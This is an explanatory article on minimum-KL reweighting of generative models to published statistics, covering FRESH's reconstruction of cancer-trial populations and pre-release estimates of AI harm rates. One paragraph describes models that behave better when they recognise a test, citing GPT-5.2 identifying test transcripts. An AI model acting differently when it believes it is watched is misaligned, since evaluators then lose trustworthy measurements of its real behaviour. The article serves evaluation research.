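# Minimum-KL reweighting of generative models to published statistics, and its use for estimating rare AI harms before release

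## Reconstructing individual cases from published totals

Minimum-KL reweighting is a statistical method for making a collection of simulated cases agree with published figures about a real group. Each simulated case gets a weight that sets how much it counts. The statistician chooses the weights so that the weighted totals equal the published ones and the collection changes as little as possible. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, defines the size of the change. In 2026, researchers at the company Unlearn.AI used the method, under the name FRESH, to reconstruct the patient populations of cancer trials. AI developers face a similar problem when they try to estimate, before releasing a model, how often it will do something harmful in real use.

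Whoever runs a clinical trial or a chatbot has a record of every patient or conversation, but usually publishes only tables, percentages and curves. Outsiders have to work from these, though most of their questions are about particular cases, such as how long the women whose cancer had spread to the liver survived, or how the chatbot answered people who asked about a drug overdose.

### A trial report and a usage study

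BREAKWATER is a phase 3 trial, supported by Pfizer, in people with metastatic colorectal cancer whose tumours carry the BRAF V600E mutation. *Encorafenib, cetuximab and chemotherapy in BRAF-mutant colorectal cancer* (Kopetz, Yoshino and colleagues, 2025) includes a table of about a dozen baseline characteristics for the 243 patients in the control arm, who received standard treatment. Their median age was 62, 119 were men and 124 were women, and 156 had metastases in the liver. The paper also includes a survival curve, which plots the estimated share of patients still alive at each time after entering the trial. For the control arm, that share was 87.1% at six months and 66.1% at twelve. The paper contains no patient records. Researchers can request them from Pfizer starting 24 months after a study ends, but they must submit a proposal that meets its criteria and sign a data access agreement.

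In *IPDfromKM*, Liu, Zhou and Lee (2021) call individual patient data the gold standard for analysis but add that researchers often cannot get them. In *SynthIPD*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2025) attribute this to privacy concerns, the cost of sharing and restrictive access. Guyot, Ades and colleagues (2012), in *Enhanced secondary analysis of survival data*, devised an algorithm that closely approximates individual survival times from a published survival curve. But the curve does not link these times to patient characteristics, such as whether a patient who died at month nine was a man or a woman, or had liver metastases.

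The AI example comes from OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, which summarizes what the company describes as the largest study of consumer use of its chatbot. The sample held about 1.1 million de-identified conversations from May 2024 to June 2025, according to an account from Harvard. Automated tools sorted the messages into categories, and the researchers did not read them. *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a digest from the United Nations University, reports that 49% of messages count as "asking" (for advice or information), 40% as "doing" (requesting a task) and 11% as "expressing", and that about one message in ten involves tutoring. The researchers released results only for groups of 100 or more users.

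Figures like these are aggregate statistics, meaning totals, shares, averages or quantiles that describe a group and not its members. A safety researcher would like to have a deployment rate, the share of real use after release in which a stated behaviour occurs. Such a rate needs a unit. Ten harmful replies per 100,000 messages is different from ten affected users per 100,000 users, since some people send far more messages than others. The usage shares do not give a deployment rate for any harm or show how harmful replies divide between the people who were asking and the people who wanted something done.

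### Many populations, one set of totals

Even a long baseline table is not enough to reconstruct the individual patients, because it counts each characteristic separately. For example, Kopetz and colleagues give the number of men in the control arm and the number of patients with liver metastases, but not the number of men with liver metastases.

| BREAKWATER control arm | Liver metastases | No liver metastases | Total |
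|---|---|---|---|
| Men | ? | ? | 119 |
| Women | ? | ? | 124 |
| Total | 156 | 87 | 243 |

Once one of the four empty cells is filled in, subtraction gives the other three, so the number of men with liver metastases determines the whole table. Only 87 patients had no liver metastases, so at least 119 − 87 = 32 of the 119 men must have had them, and all 119 could have. Every whole number from 32 to 119 is possible, which makes 88 different tables with identical totals. If the number is 32, then 27% of the men and all of the women had liver metastases. If it is 119, then all of the men and 30% of the women did.

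Adding more characteristics makes the problem harder. Twenty yes-or-no characteristics give twenty published totals but 2²⁰, or about a million, possible combinations for each patient. The problem is under-determined, meaning that many solutions fit the data, and getting a single answer requires a rule for choosing among them.

One way to choose is random search. Zhao and colleagues recover survival times from the published curve, then randomly assign patients a characteristic such as age group, matching the published counts. Their program repeatedly swaps these labels and mostly keeps the swaps that bring each subgroup's median survival closer to the published value. An advantage is that this needs no data beyond the articles. But a second run can end on a different set of labels that fits about as well, and the method gives no reason to prefer either.

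The minimum-change rule starts instead from a prior picture of what cases look like. This can be a generative model, a program that has learned from data and can produce new artificial cases of the same kind. Here, the cases are artificial patients, each with an age, a sex, a tumour, a treatment and a survival time. Their distribution before any reweighting is the reference distribution. Each published figure then becomes a constraint, a requirement that the average of a stated function equal the published value. For the share of men, the function is 1 for a man and 0 for a woman, and its average must be 119/243, or 0.49. A median can also be written as a constraint. If median survival is 14.6 months, the function is 1 for a patient who dies within 14.6 months and 0 otherwise, and its average must be one half.

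Suppose 60% of the artificial patients are men and the share must be brought down to 49%. The minimum-change rule gives every man the weight 0.49/0.60, about 0.82, and every woman the weight 0.51/0.40, about 1.28. Because all men get the same weight, older men keep their share among men, and the other differences the model has learned among men are also preserved. Removing all the men over seventy could also meet the constraint, but it would badly distort the age distribution.

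In the table above, the rule multiplies the weight of every man by one factor and the weight of every patient with liver metastases by another, with the factors chosen so that both totals match. The factors cancel in the odds ratio between sex and liver metastases, so that ratio keeps the value it had in the model. If the odds of liver metastases are equal for men and women in the model, the estimate is about 76 men with liver metastases. If the odds are twice as high for men, it is about 86, and if they are half as high, about 67. All three estimates match the published totals exactly. The totals only limit the number to between 32 and 119, and the model determines the estimate within that range.

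Minimum-KL reweighting adds no association between characteristics that the model did not already contain, which is sensible for someone who trusts the model. But it also leaves the model's mistaken associations uncorrected unless a published figure bears on them.

### FRESH and its ancestry

*FRESH*, short for Fusion of Recent Evidence and Subject Histories, applies the rule to clinical trials. Its five authors (F. Fuller, D. Bertolini, S. Liang, J. Christopher and A. Smith) work at Unlearn.AI in San Francisco. They first posted the paper in May 2026 and revised it in October. Unlearn has a commercial interest in the result. On its sales page, *Design clinical trials with speed and rigor*, it offers drug developers simulated trials and "digital twins", artificial counterparts of patients that let a trial enrol fewer real ones.

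The BREAKWATER trial shows why a company would want such a method. Unlearn's *From Data Matching to Trial-Calibrated Digital Twins in Oncology* (2026) reports that only five patients in the company's data fully met the trial's entry criteria, too few to estimate a survival curve. But the same data included nearly 800 patients with the BRAF V600E mutation across different cancers and treatments, and a model can learn something from them about the mutation's effects. Unlearn trained its model on roughly 300,000 tumour biopsies. Only a subset came with clinical features, treatments and outcomes, so the model was trained on far more data about tumour genetics than about survival.

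FRESH needs a generative model that can produce artificial patients as they would look on entering a trial, and can produce an outcome for a patient with stated characteristics. The part that produces outcomes is the conditional outcome model. The generative model's internal workings don't matter. FRESH takes three inputs from the published trial: the entry criteria, the baseline table and a list of outcome statistics, such as median survival and the share alive at one year. It returns a set of weighted artificial patients with simulated survival times, whose summary statistics match the chosen published ones. An analyst can treat this set much like a patient-level dataset and estimate outcomes for subgroups that the trial report didn't tabulate. Fuller and colleagues warn that these estimates are only as good as the relationships inside the model.

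The rule is much older. Survey statisticians call it raking and use it when a sample contains, say, too few men and too many pensioners. They scale the weights to match one census total, then the next, and repeat the process until the weights match all the totals. In 1957 the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed choosing the distribution that matches a few known averages while assuming as little else as possible. In 1975 Imre Csiszár worked out the geometry of the closest distribution under constraints. Medical statisticians use a version called matching-adjusted indirect comparison, which James Signorovitch and colleagues described in 2010. They reweight the patient records of one trial until its averages match the published baseline table of another, which makes the comparison of outcomes fairer.

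Users of simulators also took up the idea. In finance, Marco Avellaneda and colleagues reweighted simulated price paths in 2001 to reproduce market prices. In molecular physics, the simulated cases are arrangements of atoms, and laboratory measurements serve as the published totals. Cesari, Reißer and Bussi (2018) review these techniques in *Using the Maximum Entropy Principle to Combine Simulations and Solution Experiments* and stress that the result is, by design, the distribution closest to the prior among those that fit the experiments. An appendix to *Minimum-Excess-Work Guidance* (2025) briefly derives the same weights, going from Jaynes's principle to the smallest KL divergence. In 2021 Muhammad Khalifa and colleagues applied the idea to language models. Among the distributions over texts that met stated averages, they looked for the one closest to a trained model's own, and then trained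 the model towards it.

Fuller and colleagues claim that their combination of two steps is new. They use a generative model, fitted to separate data, in place of the patient records that matching-adjusted indirect comparison requires, and then use each trial's published outcomes to correct the model's predictions of outcomes. The first step matters most for an AI evaluator, because someone outside an AI company has no conversation records either.

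### Why evaluation prompts differ from real use

An evaluator has a pool of prompts (texts sent to a model) and the new model's replies to them. The pool supplies the reference distribution, and published usage shares supply the constraints. The harm rate in real use corresponds to the empty cell in the table.

The pool needs correcting because nobody assembled it to resemble real use. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), developers across the industry test new models on a mix of synthetic prompts, handwritten prompts and prompts from real traffic, and they deliberately select difficult, severe or adversarial ones. This suits stress testing, where developers may need a hundred examples of a dangerous request that occurs once in a million messages and a random sample of traffic would probably contain none. But it also means that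 the frequency of a harm in the pool is not a reliable estimate of its frequency in real use. Evaluators also tend to build tests around harms they already have in mind, in contexts where those harms have occurred before, so the pool overrepresents known failures and underrepresents ones that nobody has thought of.

In a made-up example, half of a pool consists of adversarial prompts, on which the model misbehaves 4% of the time, and half consists of ordinary prompts, on which it misbehaves once in 10,000. The raw rate in the pool is about 2%. If one message in a thousand is adversarial in real use, the deployment rate is 0.001 × 4% + 0.999 × 0.01%, or about 14 per 100,000 messages, so the raw rate is more than 140 times too high. An evaluator who knew the true share of adversarial messages could get the right answer by weighting the pool to match, as long as its adversarial prompts resemble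 the ones real users send.

Reweighting also cannot correct for a model that behaves better when it recognises a test. Such a model will give replies in the pool that it would not give to a user, and reweighting changes only how much each reply counts. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether transcripts came from real use or from a test, the model labelled 5.4% of real traffic as a test and almost 100% of the transcripts from traditional test sets. OpenAI's remedy is deployment simulation, in which the company replays conversations from earlier use with the new model, so the method requires access to those conversations.

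A weighted pool can match the published totals and still give a wrong estimate of a harm rate that was not among them. An evaluator who has only the published shares can check the match in a minute with arithmetic; this check is called calibration recovery. Checking the harm rate requires a held-out forecast, which is a prediction scored against results that played no part in making it. Suppose the adversarial prompts in the made-up pool are spread evenly over asking, doing and expressing. An evaluator can then reweight the pool to exactly 49%, 40% and 11%, but adversarial prompts will still have half the weight, and the estimated harm rate will still be 2%.

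## The minimum-KL distribution and how it is computed

Published shares are more useful when their categories separate prompts on which a model often fails from prompts on which it rarely fails. Suppose a pool contains ordinary requests, coding requests and messages from people in distress. An evaluator has run a new model on all of them, and a usage report gives each type's share of real use.

| Prompt type | Share of pool | Failure rate | Published share of use | Weight |
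|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50% | 0.01% | 89.8% | 1.796 |
| Coding | 40% | 0.02% | 10% | 0.25 |
| Distress | 10% | 1% | 0.2% | 0.02 |

In the pool, the model fails on 113 prompts per 100,000, and distress prompts account for 100 of those failures. The weight for each prompt type is its published share divided by its pool share. After weighting, ordinary prompts contribute about 9 failures per 100,000 messages and the other two types contribute 2 each, so the estimated deployment rate is 13.0 per 100,000.

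Simple division works here because the report gives the share of every prompt type. If it gave only the distress share, the evaluator would have to split the remaining 99.8% between ordinary and coding prompts, and any split would be consistent with the report. The minimum-change rule picks one split, but applying it requires an exact measure of change.

### KL divergence and the constrained problem

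Write P for the reference distribution and Q for a candidate to replace it. The KL divergence of Q from P is

D(Q‖P) = Σₓ Q(x) log [Q(x) / P(x)]

where the sum runs over all possible cases x. (For continuous quantities it becomes an integral.) The ratio Q(x)/P(x) is the weight on case x, so the divergence is the average logarithm of the weight under the new distribution. For the three published shares it comes to

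0.898 log 1.796 + 0.1 log 0.25 + 0.002 log 0.02 = 0.526 − 0.139 − 0.008 = 0.379 nats.

KL divergence is measured in nats here because the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is infinite if Q gives any probability to a case that has zero probability under P, so reweighting cannot add a kind of case that the reference lacks. It also depends on the order of the two distributions, so D(P‖Q), which is 0.653 nats in the example, generally differs from D(Q‖P).

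The full problem is to

minimise D(Q‖P) subject to E_Q[h_j] = c_j for j = 1, …, J.

Here h_j is the function in constraint j, c_j is its published value and E_Q is the average under Q. Csiszár calls the solution the I-projection of P, by analogy with the perpendicular projection of a point onto a plane.

### The exponential tilt

Lagrange's method attaches a multiplier λ_j to each constraint, and one more, η, to the requirement that the probabilities sum to one. With a finite number of cases, the function to minimise is

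Σₓ Q(x) log [Q(x)/P(x)] − Σ_j λ_j (Σₓ Q(x) h_j(x) − c_j) − η (Σₓ Q(x) − 1).

Setting its derivative with respect to Q(x) to zero gives

log [Q(x)/P(x)] + 1 − Σ_j λ_j h_j(x) − η = 0.

Solving for Q(x), and choosing η so that the total is one, gives the exponential tilt:

Q*(x) = P(x) exp(Σ_j λ_j h_j(x)) / Z(λ), where Z(λ) = Σₓ P(x) exp(Σ_j λ_j h_j(x)).

A zero derivative only identifies a candidate, but a short calculation shows that nothing beats it. Let Q be any distribution that satisfies the constraints. The average of log [Q*(x)/P(x)] under Q is Σ_j λ_j c_j − log Z(λ), because Q gives each h_j the average c_j. Q* satisfies the same constraints, so its own average is the same number, and that number is D(Q*‖P). Therefore

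D(Q‖P) = D(Q‖Q*) + D(Q*‖P).

The term D(Q‖Q*) is positive unless Q and Q* are the same, so Q* is the only minimizer. The identity resembles Pythagoras's theorem, with divergences in place of squared lengths.

Now suppose the usage report gives only the distress share. The tilt then weights distress prompts by 0.02 and all other prompts by 0.998/0.9, or 1.109. Ordinary prompts make up 55.4% of the total and coding prompts 44.4%, still in the pool's ratio of five to four. The estimated failure rate is 16.4 per 100,000, about a quarter higher than with all three shares, because the pool has too much coding and the model fails twice as often on coding as on ordinary requests. The divergence of this solution from the pool is 0.095 nats. Adding the coding share raises the divergence to 0.379 nats. The increase of 0.284 equals the divergence of the three-share solution from the one-share solution,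 as the identity implies.

For a single yes-or-no event the multiplier has a simple meaning. If the event has probability p in the reference and c in the published figures, the tilt multiplies its odds by exp(λ), so

λ = log [c/(1−c)] − log [p/(1−p)].

The multiplier λ is the log-odds of a distress prompt in real use minus its log-odds in the pool. The odds are 1 to 499 in real use and 1 to 9 in the pool, so λ is log(9/499), or −4.02.

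### Solving for the multipliers

A pool may hold a million prompts, but with twenty published totals there are only twenty multipliers to find. The right ones minimise the dual function

Λ(λ) = log Z(λ) − Σ_j λ_j c_j.

The slope of the dual in the direction of λ_j is the average of h_j under the current tilt minus the target c_j. When every slope is zero, every constraint holds. The second derivatives are the variances and covariances of the functions h_j under the current tilt, so the dual is convex and any local minimum is a global minimum.

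A solver can start with all multipliers at zero, where the tilted distribution is the pool itself. In the one-share example, the distress share is then 10% and the target is 0.2%, so the slope is 0.098. Newton's method divides the slope by the curvature to get the size of each step, and successive steps bring the share down to 3.6%, 1.4%, 0.59%, 0.30%, 0.22% and 0.20%. Raking lowers the same function one multiplier at a time.

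Fuller and colleagues point out that the multiplier λ_j is the rate at which the minimum divergence changes as the target c_j changes. With a multiplier of −4.02, relaxing the distress target from 0.2% to 0.3% would lower the minimum divergence by only about 0.004 nats, a sign that KL divergence gives little weight to rare events. They also warn against interpreting a multiplier in isolation, since adding a constraint generally changes all of them. Adding a constraint on the coding share changes the distress multiplier from −4.02 to −4.50, although the distress target stays the same. When the published shares cover every category, one of them is redundant, and the solver should leave it out because otherwise many sets of multipliers give the same weights.

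In practice the reference is usually a finite sample, and case i gets a weight proportional to exp(Σ_j λ_j h_j(xᵢ)). *Generating DDPM-Based Samples from Tilted Distributions* (Mandal, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proves that for large samples of bounded data, no other estimator of the tilted distribution has a lower worst-case error than this reweighting. However, the constants in the paper's error bounds grow exponentially with the size of the multipliers. When the tilt is strong, the estimate depends mostly on a few heavily weighted cases.

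### Unreachable targets and soft constraints

Some targets are impossible to match with any weights. A weighted average lies between the smallest and largest values in the sample, so if the oldest artificial patient is 74, no weights will produce an average age of 75. For a yes-or-no event, the reference must contain cases of both kinds and the target must lie strictly between 0 and 1. When there are several targets, the same weights must be able to match all of them. If a report put coding at 10% of messages and coding in Python at 12%, no weights could match both figures, though each is possible by itself. Fuller and colleagues state the general condition that the list of targets must lie in the interior of the set of averages that reweighting the reference can produce.

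A target on the edge of that set has no finite multiplier. For example, λ would have to go to minus infinity to bring the share of distress prompts to exactly zero. The practical solution is to delete those cases before solving, which is how Fuller and colleagues handle a trial's entry criteria. They also dropped two published figures for survival without disease progression because the figures were for times beyond their simulator's range.

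Even an attainable target may not deserve an exact match. Published figures contain rounding and sampling error, and their definitions may differ slightly from the evaluator's. A hard constraint requires equality. A soft constraint instead adds a penalty of ½ρ(E_Q[h] − c)² to the divergence, where a larger ρ demands a closer match. The solution is still an exponential tilt, but its multiplier now satisfies

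λ = −ρ (E_Q[h] − c)

so the remaining miss is −λ/ρ. In the dual, the penalty adds λ²/(2ρ) to the function and λ/ρ to its slope. As ρ grows, the soft constraint approaches the hard one.

The size of ρ matters a good deal for a rare category. With only the distress share published, at 0.2%, the results are:

| Penalty ρ | Distress share after weighting | Failures per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.93% | 33.5 |
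| 1,000 | 0.51% | 19.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.24% | 16.8 |
| Hard constraint | 0.20% | 16.4 |

Even a penalty of 1,000 leaves the distress share at two and a half times its target, because the penalty depends on the absolute difference from the target, which is only 0.3 percentage points. An evaluator who uses soft constraints should therefore set ρ separately for each statistic.

Soft constraints also help when noise makes the targets contradict each other. *Workload-Preserving Differentially Private Synthetic Data for Causal Inference via Maximum-Entropy Calibration* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) uses the same projection to build artificial records from totals to which a data holder has added noise to protect privacy. When no distribution matches the noisy totals exactly, it solves a relaxed version of the problem.

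### Arguments for the rule

Jaynes's proposal to assume as little as possible corresponds to a reference P that gives n cases equal probability. D(Q‖P) then equals log n minus the Shannon entropy of Q, −Σ Q log Q, which measures how spread out Q is. Minimising the divergence therefore maximises the entropy. Jaynes also argued for maximising entropy because, of all the frequency tables that fit the constraints, the one with maximum entropy can arise in the greatest number of ways.

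*Sanov property, generalized I-projection and a conditional limit theorem* (Csiszár, 1984) made the counting argument precise and more general. It showed that if a large random sample from P happens to satisfy the constraints, the distribution of any one draw approaches the I-projection as the sample grows. For example, if we roll a fair die in many long sessions and keep only the sessions that average 4.5 instead of about 3.5, about 35% of the rolls we keep are sixes and about 5% are ones. These are the proportions given by the exponential tilt of a fair die to an average of 4.5.

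This theorem applies when random draws from the pool match the published mix of prompts by chance, which is not the evaluator's situation. For 1,000 draws, the probability of such a match is roughly exp(−379), or 10⁻¹⁶⁵. Real messages have a different mix from the pool because different people write them for different reasons. Fuller and colleagues therefore offer the theorem only as a heuristic. *Conditioning by Rare Sources* (Grendar, 2006) proves a parallel result for uncertainty about the source of the data. The analyst holds a prior over possible sources and learns that the source lies in a set that fits the constraints. The posterior then concentrates on a different projection, which in effect minimises the reverse divergence D(P‖Q). The counting argument therefore supports minimising KL only under a particular assumption about how the constraint came to hold.

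Other defenders start from conditions that any sensible rule should meet. In 1980 John Shore and Rodney Johnson required, among other things, a unique answer that does not depend on how the analyst labels the cases, and they concluded that only minimum KL qualifies. In 1995 Jos Uffink found a gap in their argument. As *q-Exponential Random Graphs* (2026) explains, they had assumed that separate information about two parts of a system makes the parts independent in the solution, even when nothing guarantees that they are. Without this assumption, a family of entropies meets their conditions, as *Foundations of entropy in complex systems* (2026) also reports.

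In *Why Least Squares and Maximum Entropy?*, Csiszár (1991) starts from basic postulates that imply only that the rule minimises some measure of distance from a prior guess. Further postulates narrow the choice to particular families of distances, with least squares and minimum KL as special cases. One of these families is the f-divergences, which average a convex function of the weights over the reference. In *Reformulation Invariance and the Axiomatic Foundations of Inference*, Trésor, van de Laar and de Vries (2026) derive the f-divergences from the idea that equivalent descriptions of a problem should give the same answer. Suppose someone wants to estimate how many people are in each room of a building. Information about the first floor should not affect the estimates for other floors, and totals by floor should give the same floor estimates whether or not the description mentions rooms.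 They add two further independence requirements to single out KL, which closes Uffink's gap only for someone who accepts those requirements.

### What other divergences would do

The choice of divergence makes no difference in the three-type example, because every standard f-divergence, including reverse KL and chi-squared distance, gives equal weights to cases in the same published category. The estimate is 13.0 failures per 100,000 with three shares and 16.4 with one. Different divergences give different weights when categories overlap. Suppose half the prompts in a pool are in English and half are about work, the two traits are independent, and a usage report lists each share as 70%.

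| Measure minimised | Form of the weight | Prompts both in English and about work |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | Exponential of a weighted sum | 49% |
| Reverse KL | Reciprocal of a weighted sum | 51% |
| Chi-squared distance | Weighted sum | 45% |

Minimizing KL keeps language and topic independent, so the share of prompts with both features is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Reverse KL, used in the statistical method called empirical likelihood, introduces a positive association, and chi-squared distance introduces a negative one. Chi-squared weights are easy to compute but can fall below zero. If both targets were 80%, prompts with neither feature would get a weight of −0.2 unless the evaluator forbade negative weights.

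Independence is a reasonable default when nothing is known about the association, but it may not hold for real users. *Generalized Maximum Entropy* (2025) makes this point about complex systems, whose parts often interact too strongly for Shannon entropy to be suitable. Fuller and colleagues choose KL mainly for practical reasons. It is the only f-divergence whose solution always has the exponential form, which makes the multipliers easier to interpret and lets their sampler skip computing Z.

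### Dependence on the reference

These arguments don't determine which reference to use, except that treating all cases alike leads to a uniform one. Asiaee and Aryan list three candidates for their problem: a uniform distribution, a product of the separate published distributions, and a public dataset about the population. With only the distress share published, using the pool as the reference gave an estimate of 16.4 failures per 100,000. A uniform reference over the three types gives 17.0, and a pool with nine ordinary prompts for every coding prompt gives 13.0. An evaluator could get any estimate between 12.0 and 22.0 just by changing the ratio of ordinary to coding prompts.

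Trésor and colleagues argue that some fixed rule of this kind is unavoidable. If the information concerns only a group's total share, the proportions within the group should not depend on that total, since otherwise the rule would add information about them that nobody supplied. In the example, ordinary and coding prompts make up the non-distress group, and their ratio stays at five to four whether distress makes up 10% of messages or 0.2%. An evaluator with better evidence about the ratio among real users should put it into the reference or add it as a constraint.

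### The Judy Benjamin problem

Bas van Fraassen raised a different objection, using a character from the film *Private Benjamin*. Judy Benjamin is lost during war games. She thinks she is equally likely to be in friendly Blue territory or enemy Red territory and, if in Red, equally likely to be in the headquarters area or the second company's area. Her own headquarters then radios that, if she is in Red territory, the probability is 3/4 that she is in the Red headquarters area. In *A Problem for Relative Information Minimizers in Probability Kinematics*, van Fraassen (1981) calculated that minimum KL raises the probability of Blue from 0.50 to 0.53, or to about 0.58 if the radioed probability is 7/8. Most people feel that the message tells her nothing about whether she is in Red territory, so the probability of Blue should stay at 0.50.

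The same thing can happen to an evaluator. Suppose half of the pool's distress prompts come from adults and half from teenagers, but a usage report shows that adults write three quarters of distress messages. Minimum KL then lowers the overall distress share from 10% to 8.9%, although the report contains no information about how common distress is.

Peter Williams, whose defence of the rule had prompted the paper, replied with a limiting case that Van Fraassen added in a footnote. As the stated probability approaches 1, the message comes to mean that Judy is not in the second company's area. Ordinary conditioning on that fact raises the probability of Blue to 2/3. A rule that always left Blue at 1/2 would therefore either contradict conditioning or make the probability jump at the limit.

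Grove and Halpern (2013), in *Probability Update*, answer that the message is information about what headquarters believes, and that Judy should condition on having heard it. They model her uncertainty about those beliefs and find that the probability of Blue stays at 1/2 whatever probability the message states. They avoid Williams's limit by reading a stated probability of 1 as "very close to 1", which does not quite exclude the second company's area. The result also depends on assumptions about which messages headquarters could have sent and on a particular uniform prior over its beliefs. More broadly, they advise considering where a piece of information came from before applying a mechanical rule to it.

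Vasudevan (2020), in *Entropy and Insufficient Reason*, defends Judy's shift as a form of charity towards her informant, in which Judy assumes that the message leaves out nothing relevant. She might assume this about a message from her own headquarters, but an evaluator has much less reason to assume it about a usage report, which leaves out a great deal.

Eva, Hartmann and Rafiee Rad (2019), in *Learning From Conditionals*, show that different f-divergences give Judy different answers, and they favour reverse KL because, they argue, it serves the accuracy of her beliefs. Reverse KL leaves Blue at 1/2, and it would leave the distress share at 10%. But it also creates the unsupported association between English and work in the overlapping-category example, so switching divergences replaces one odd result with another. An evaluator can more simply keep KL and add a constraint that holds the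 distress share at its published value or, if none was published, at its value in the pool. As a similar safeguard, FRESH holds the patient population fixed while it adjusts the outcomes.

When a report gives shares for categories that do not overlap, minimum KL reduces to an older rule from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, which sets each category to its new share and keeps the proportions within it unchanged. Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Updating Probabilities*, find that Jeffrey's rule gives the right answer if, within each category, the chance of receiving the report does not depend on which case is the true one. Where Jeffrey's rule does not apply, they find that minimum KL agrees with full conditioning only in trivial cases. A company would violate the condition for Jeffrey's rule by withholding its usage shares in months when distress messages were unusually severe. Its published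 distress share could be accurate for every month it covered, but the evaluator would be applying it to prompts milder than the ones the model will receive.

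## Adjusting the population, then the outcomes

In stage 1, FRESH weights artificial patients until they match a trial's baseline table. In stage 2, it keeps those weights and adjusts the patients' survival times until they match the trial's survival figures. Both stages are I-projections, so their solutions are exponential tilts. For an AI evaluator, the prompts that users send correspond to the patients, and the model's replies correspond to the survival times.

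Fuller and colleagues demonstrate the procedure on two trials in metastatic pancreatic cancer. Median survival was 8.5 months in the experimental arm of MPACT, where patients received gemcitabine with nab-paclitaxel, and 11.1 months in the experimental arm of PRODIGE-4, where they received the drug combination FOLFIRINOX. But PRODIGE-4 excluded people over 75 and people too ill to do any work, while MPACT admitted some of both. A fair comparison has to separate the effects of the drugs from the effects of differences between the patients.

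### Stage 1: weighting the patients

The generative model first draws several hundred thousand artificial patients as they would be on entering a trial. A filter then discards those who do not meet the entry criteria. For PRODIGE-4, it keeps patients aged 18 to 75 with metastatic pancreatic adenocarcinoma, no earlier drug treatment for it, no brain metastases and a score of 0 or 1 on the ECOG scale, on which 0 means fully active. The filter cannot apply criteria missing from the model's training data, such as organ function or pregnancy.

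A solver then finds the weights for the remaining patients. In the weighted PRODIGE-4 population, half the patients must be 61 or younger, 62% must be men, 62.4% must have an ECOG score of 1, the median number of metastatic sites must be two, and everyone must receive FOLFIRINOX. Some artificial patients have incomplete records, and a small penalty moves weight away from them wherever patients with complete records can meet the targets.

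Turning a published table into constraints can take some judgement. The MPACT report gives patients' fitness on the 100-point Karnofsky scale, so Fuller and colleagues used a published rule of thumb to convert it to ECOG scores. A mistake in the conversion would produce a wrong target, and the weights would match that target as exactly as they would a correct one.

Stage 1 applies an established method, entropy balancing, to new material. The political scientist Jens Hainmueller proposed it in 2012 for studies where treatment was not randomly assigned. The analyst reweights the untreated people until their average age, income and so on equal those of the treated, while keeping Σ wᵢ log wᵢ as small as possible. If the N weights average one, that sum divided by N is the KL divergence of the weighted sample from the unweighted one, so entropy balancing solves the same problem as Stage 1.

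Matching-adjusted indirect comparison looks different at first. If b is the list of published averages to be matched, patient i gets the weight exp(α·(φ(xᵢ) − b)), where φ(xᵢ) lists the patient's characteristics, and the analyst chooses α to minimise the sum of the weights,

Σᵢ exp(α·(φ(xᵢ) − b)).

At the minimum the slope is zero, so Σᵢ wᵢ(φ(xᵢ) − b) = 0, and the weighted averages equal b. Apart from a constant, the logarithm of the sum is also the dual function that gives the minimum-KL multipliers, so α equals those multipliers. David Phillippo and colleagues published this equivalence in 2020.

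The main difference is that FRESH weights artificial patients. The analyst can generate any number of these patients, but their outcomes come only from the model.

### Effective sample size

Unequal weights make a sample less useful, because heavily weighted cases dominate the averages. The effective sample size measures the loss:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

The effective sample size equals the actual number of cases if all weights are equal, and approaches one if a single case has nearly all the weight. In the earlier example, reweighting lowered the share of men from 60% to 49%. With 1,000 artificial patients, each of the 600 men would have a weight of 0.82 and each of the 400 women a weight of 1.28. The effective sample size would then be 952, about 5% smaller than the actual sample.

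Fuller and colleagues used three weighting steps for the pancreatic trials. In the last, they reweighted the artificial MPACT patients, whose survival times they had already fitted, to match PRODIGE-4's baseline table. This estimates how patients like those in PRODIGE-4 would have fared on MPACT's drugs.

| Weighting step | Artificial patients | Effective sample size | Share of nominal size | Largest weight relative to average |
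|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPACT baseline | 282,092 | 127,742 | 45% | 3.6 |
| PRODIGE-4 baseline | 175,782 | 151,513 | 86% | 1.7 |
| MPACT patients to PRODIGE-4 baseline | 171,562 | 144,727 | 84% | 1.9 |

The 45% for MPACT comes from many near-zero weights, not from a few very heavy ones. A quarter of the patients have less than 2% of the average weight, while the heaviest 5% carry 17% of the total. The BREAKWATER reconstruction required a larger adjustment. When Fuller and colleagues weighted 26,263 eligible artificial patients to match that trial's baseline table, the effective sample size fell to 4,208, or 16%. The heaviest 5% of patients carried 39% of the weight, and one patient counted 72 times as much as the average.

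In a matching-adjusted indirect comparison, an effective sample size of 135 from 300 patients means that the weighted records are worth about as much as 135 real patients. Fuller and colleagues warn that their figures measure only computing efficiency, because their patients are artificial. Drawing ten times as many would multiply the effective sample size by ten without adding any knowledge about pancreatic cancer. PRODIGE-4's survival curve for FOLFIRINOX rests on 126 deaths, and an effective sample size of 151,513 does not make that curve more certain. Likewise, when an evaluator generates a million artificial prompts, the effective sample size measures only computing efficiency.

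### Stage 2: tilting the outcomes

After Stage 1 the artificial patients resemble those in the trial, but their survival times still come from the unadjusted model. Write K₀(y | x) for the conditional outcome model, which gives the probability that a patient with characteristics x survives for a time y. Stage 2 replaces it with

K*(y | x) = K₀(y | x) exp(Σ_j λ_j f_j(x, y)) / Z(λ | x).

All patients share the same multipliers λ_j, but each has a separate normalising constant Z(λ | x), which makes that patient's outcome probabilities sum to one. Stage 2 therefore cannot change a patient's weight in the population. K* has the smallest average KL divergence from K₀ among all outcome models that reproduce the survival figures for the weighted population.

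Suppose half the weighted patients have slow-growing tumours and half have fast-growing ones. The model gives the slow-growing group a 30% risk of dying within a year and the fast-growing group a 70% risk. The average is 50%, but the trial's published figure is 40%. Stage 2 multiplies every patient's odds of death by 0.618, which changes the risks to 21% and 59% and brings the average to 40%. Patients with fast-growing tumours still have a much higher risk because the model had learned that these tumours are more deadly.

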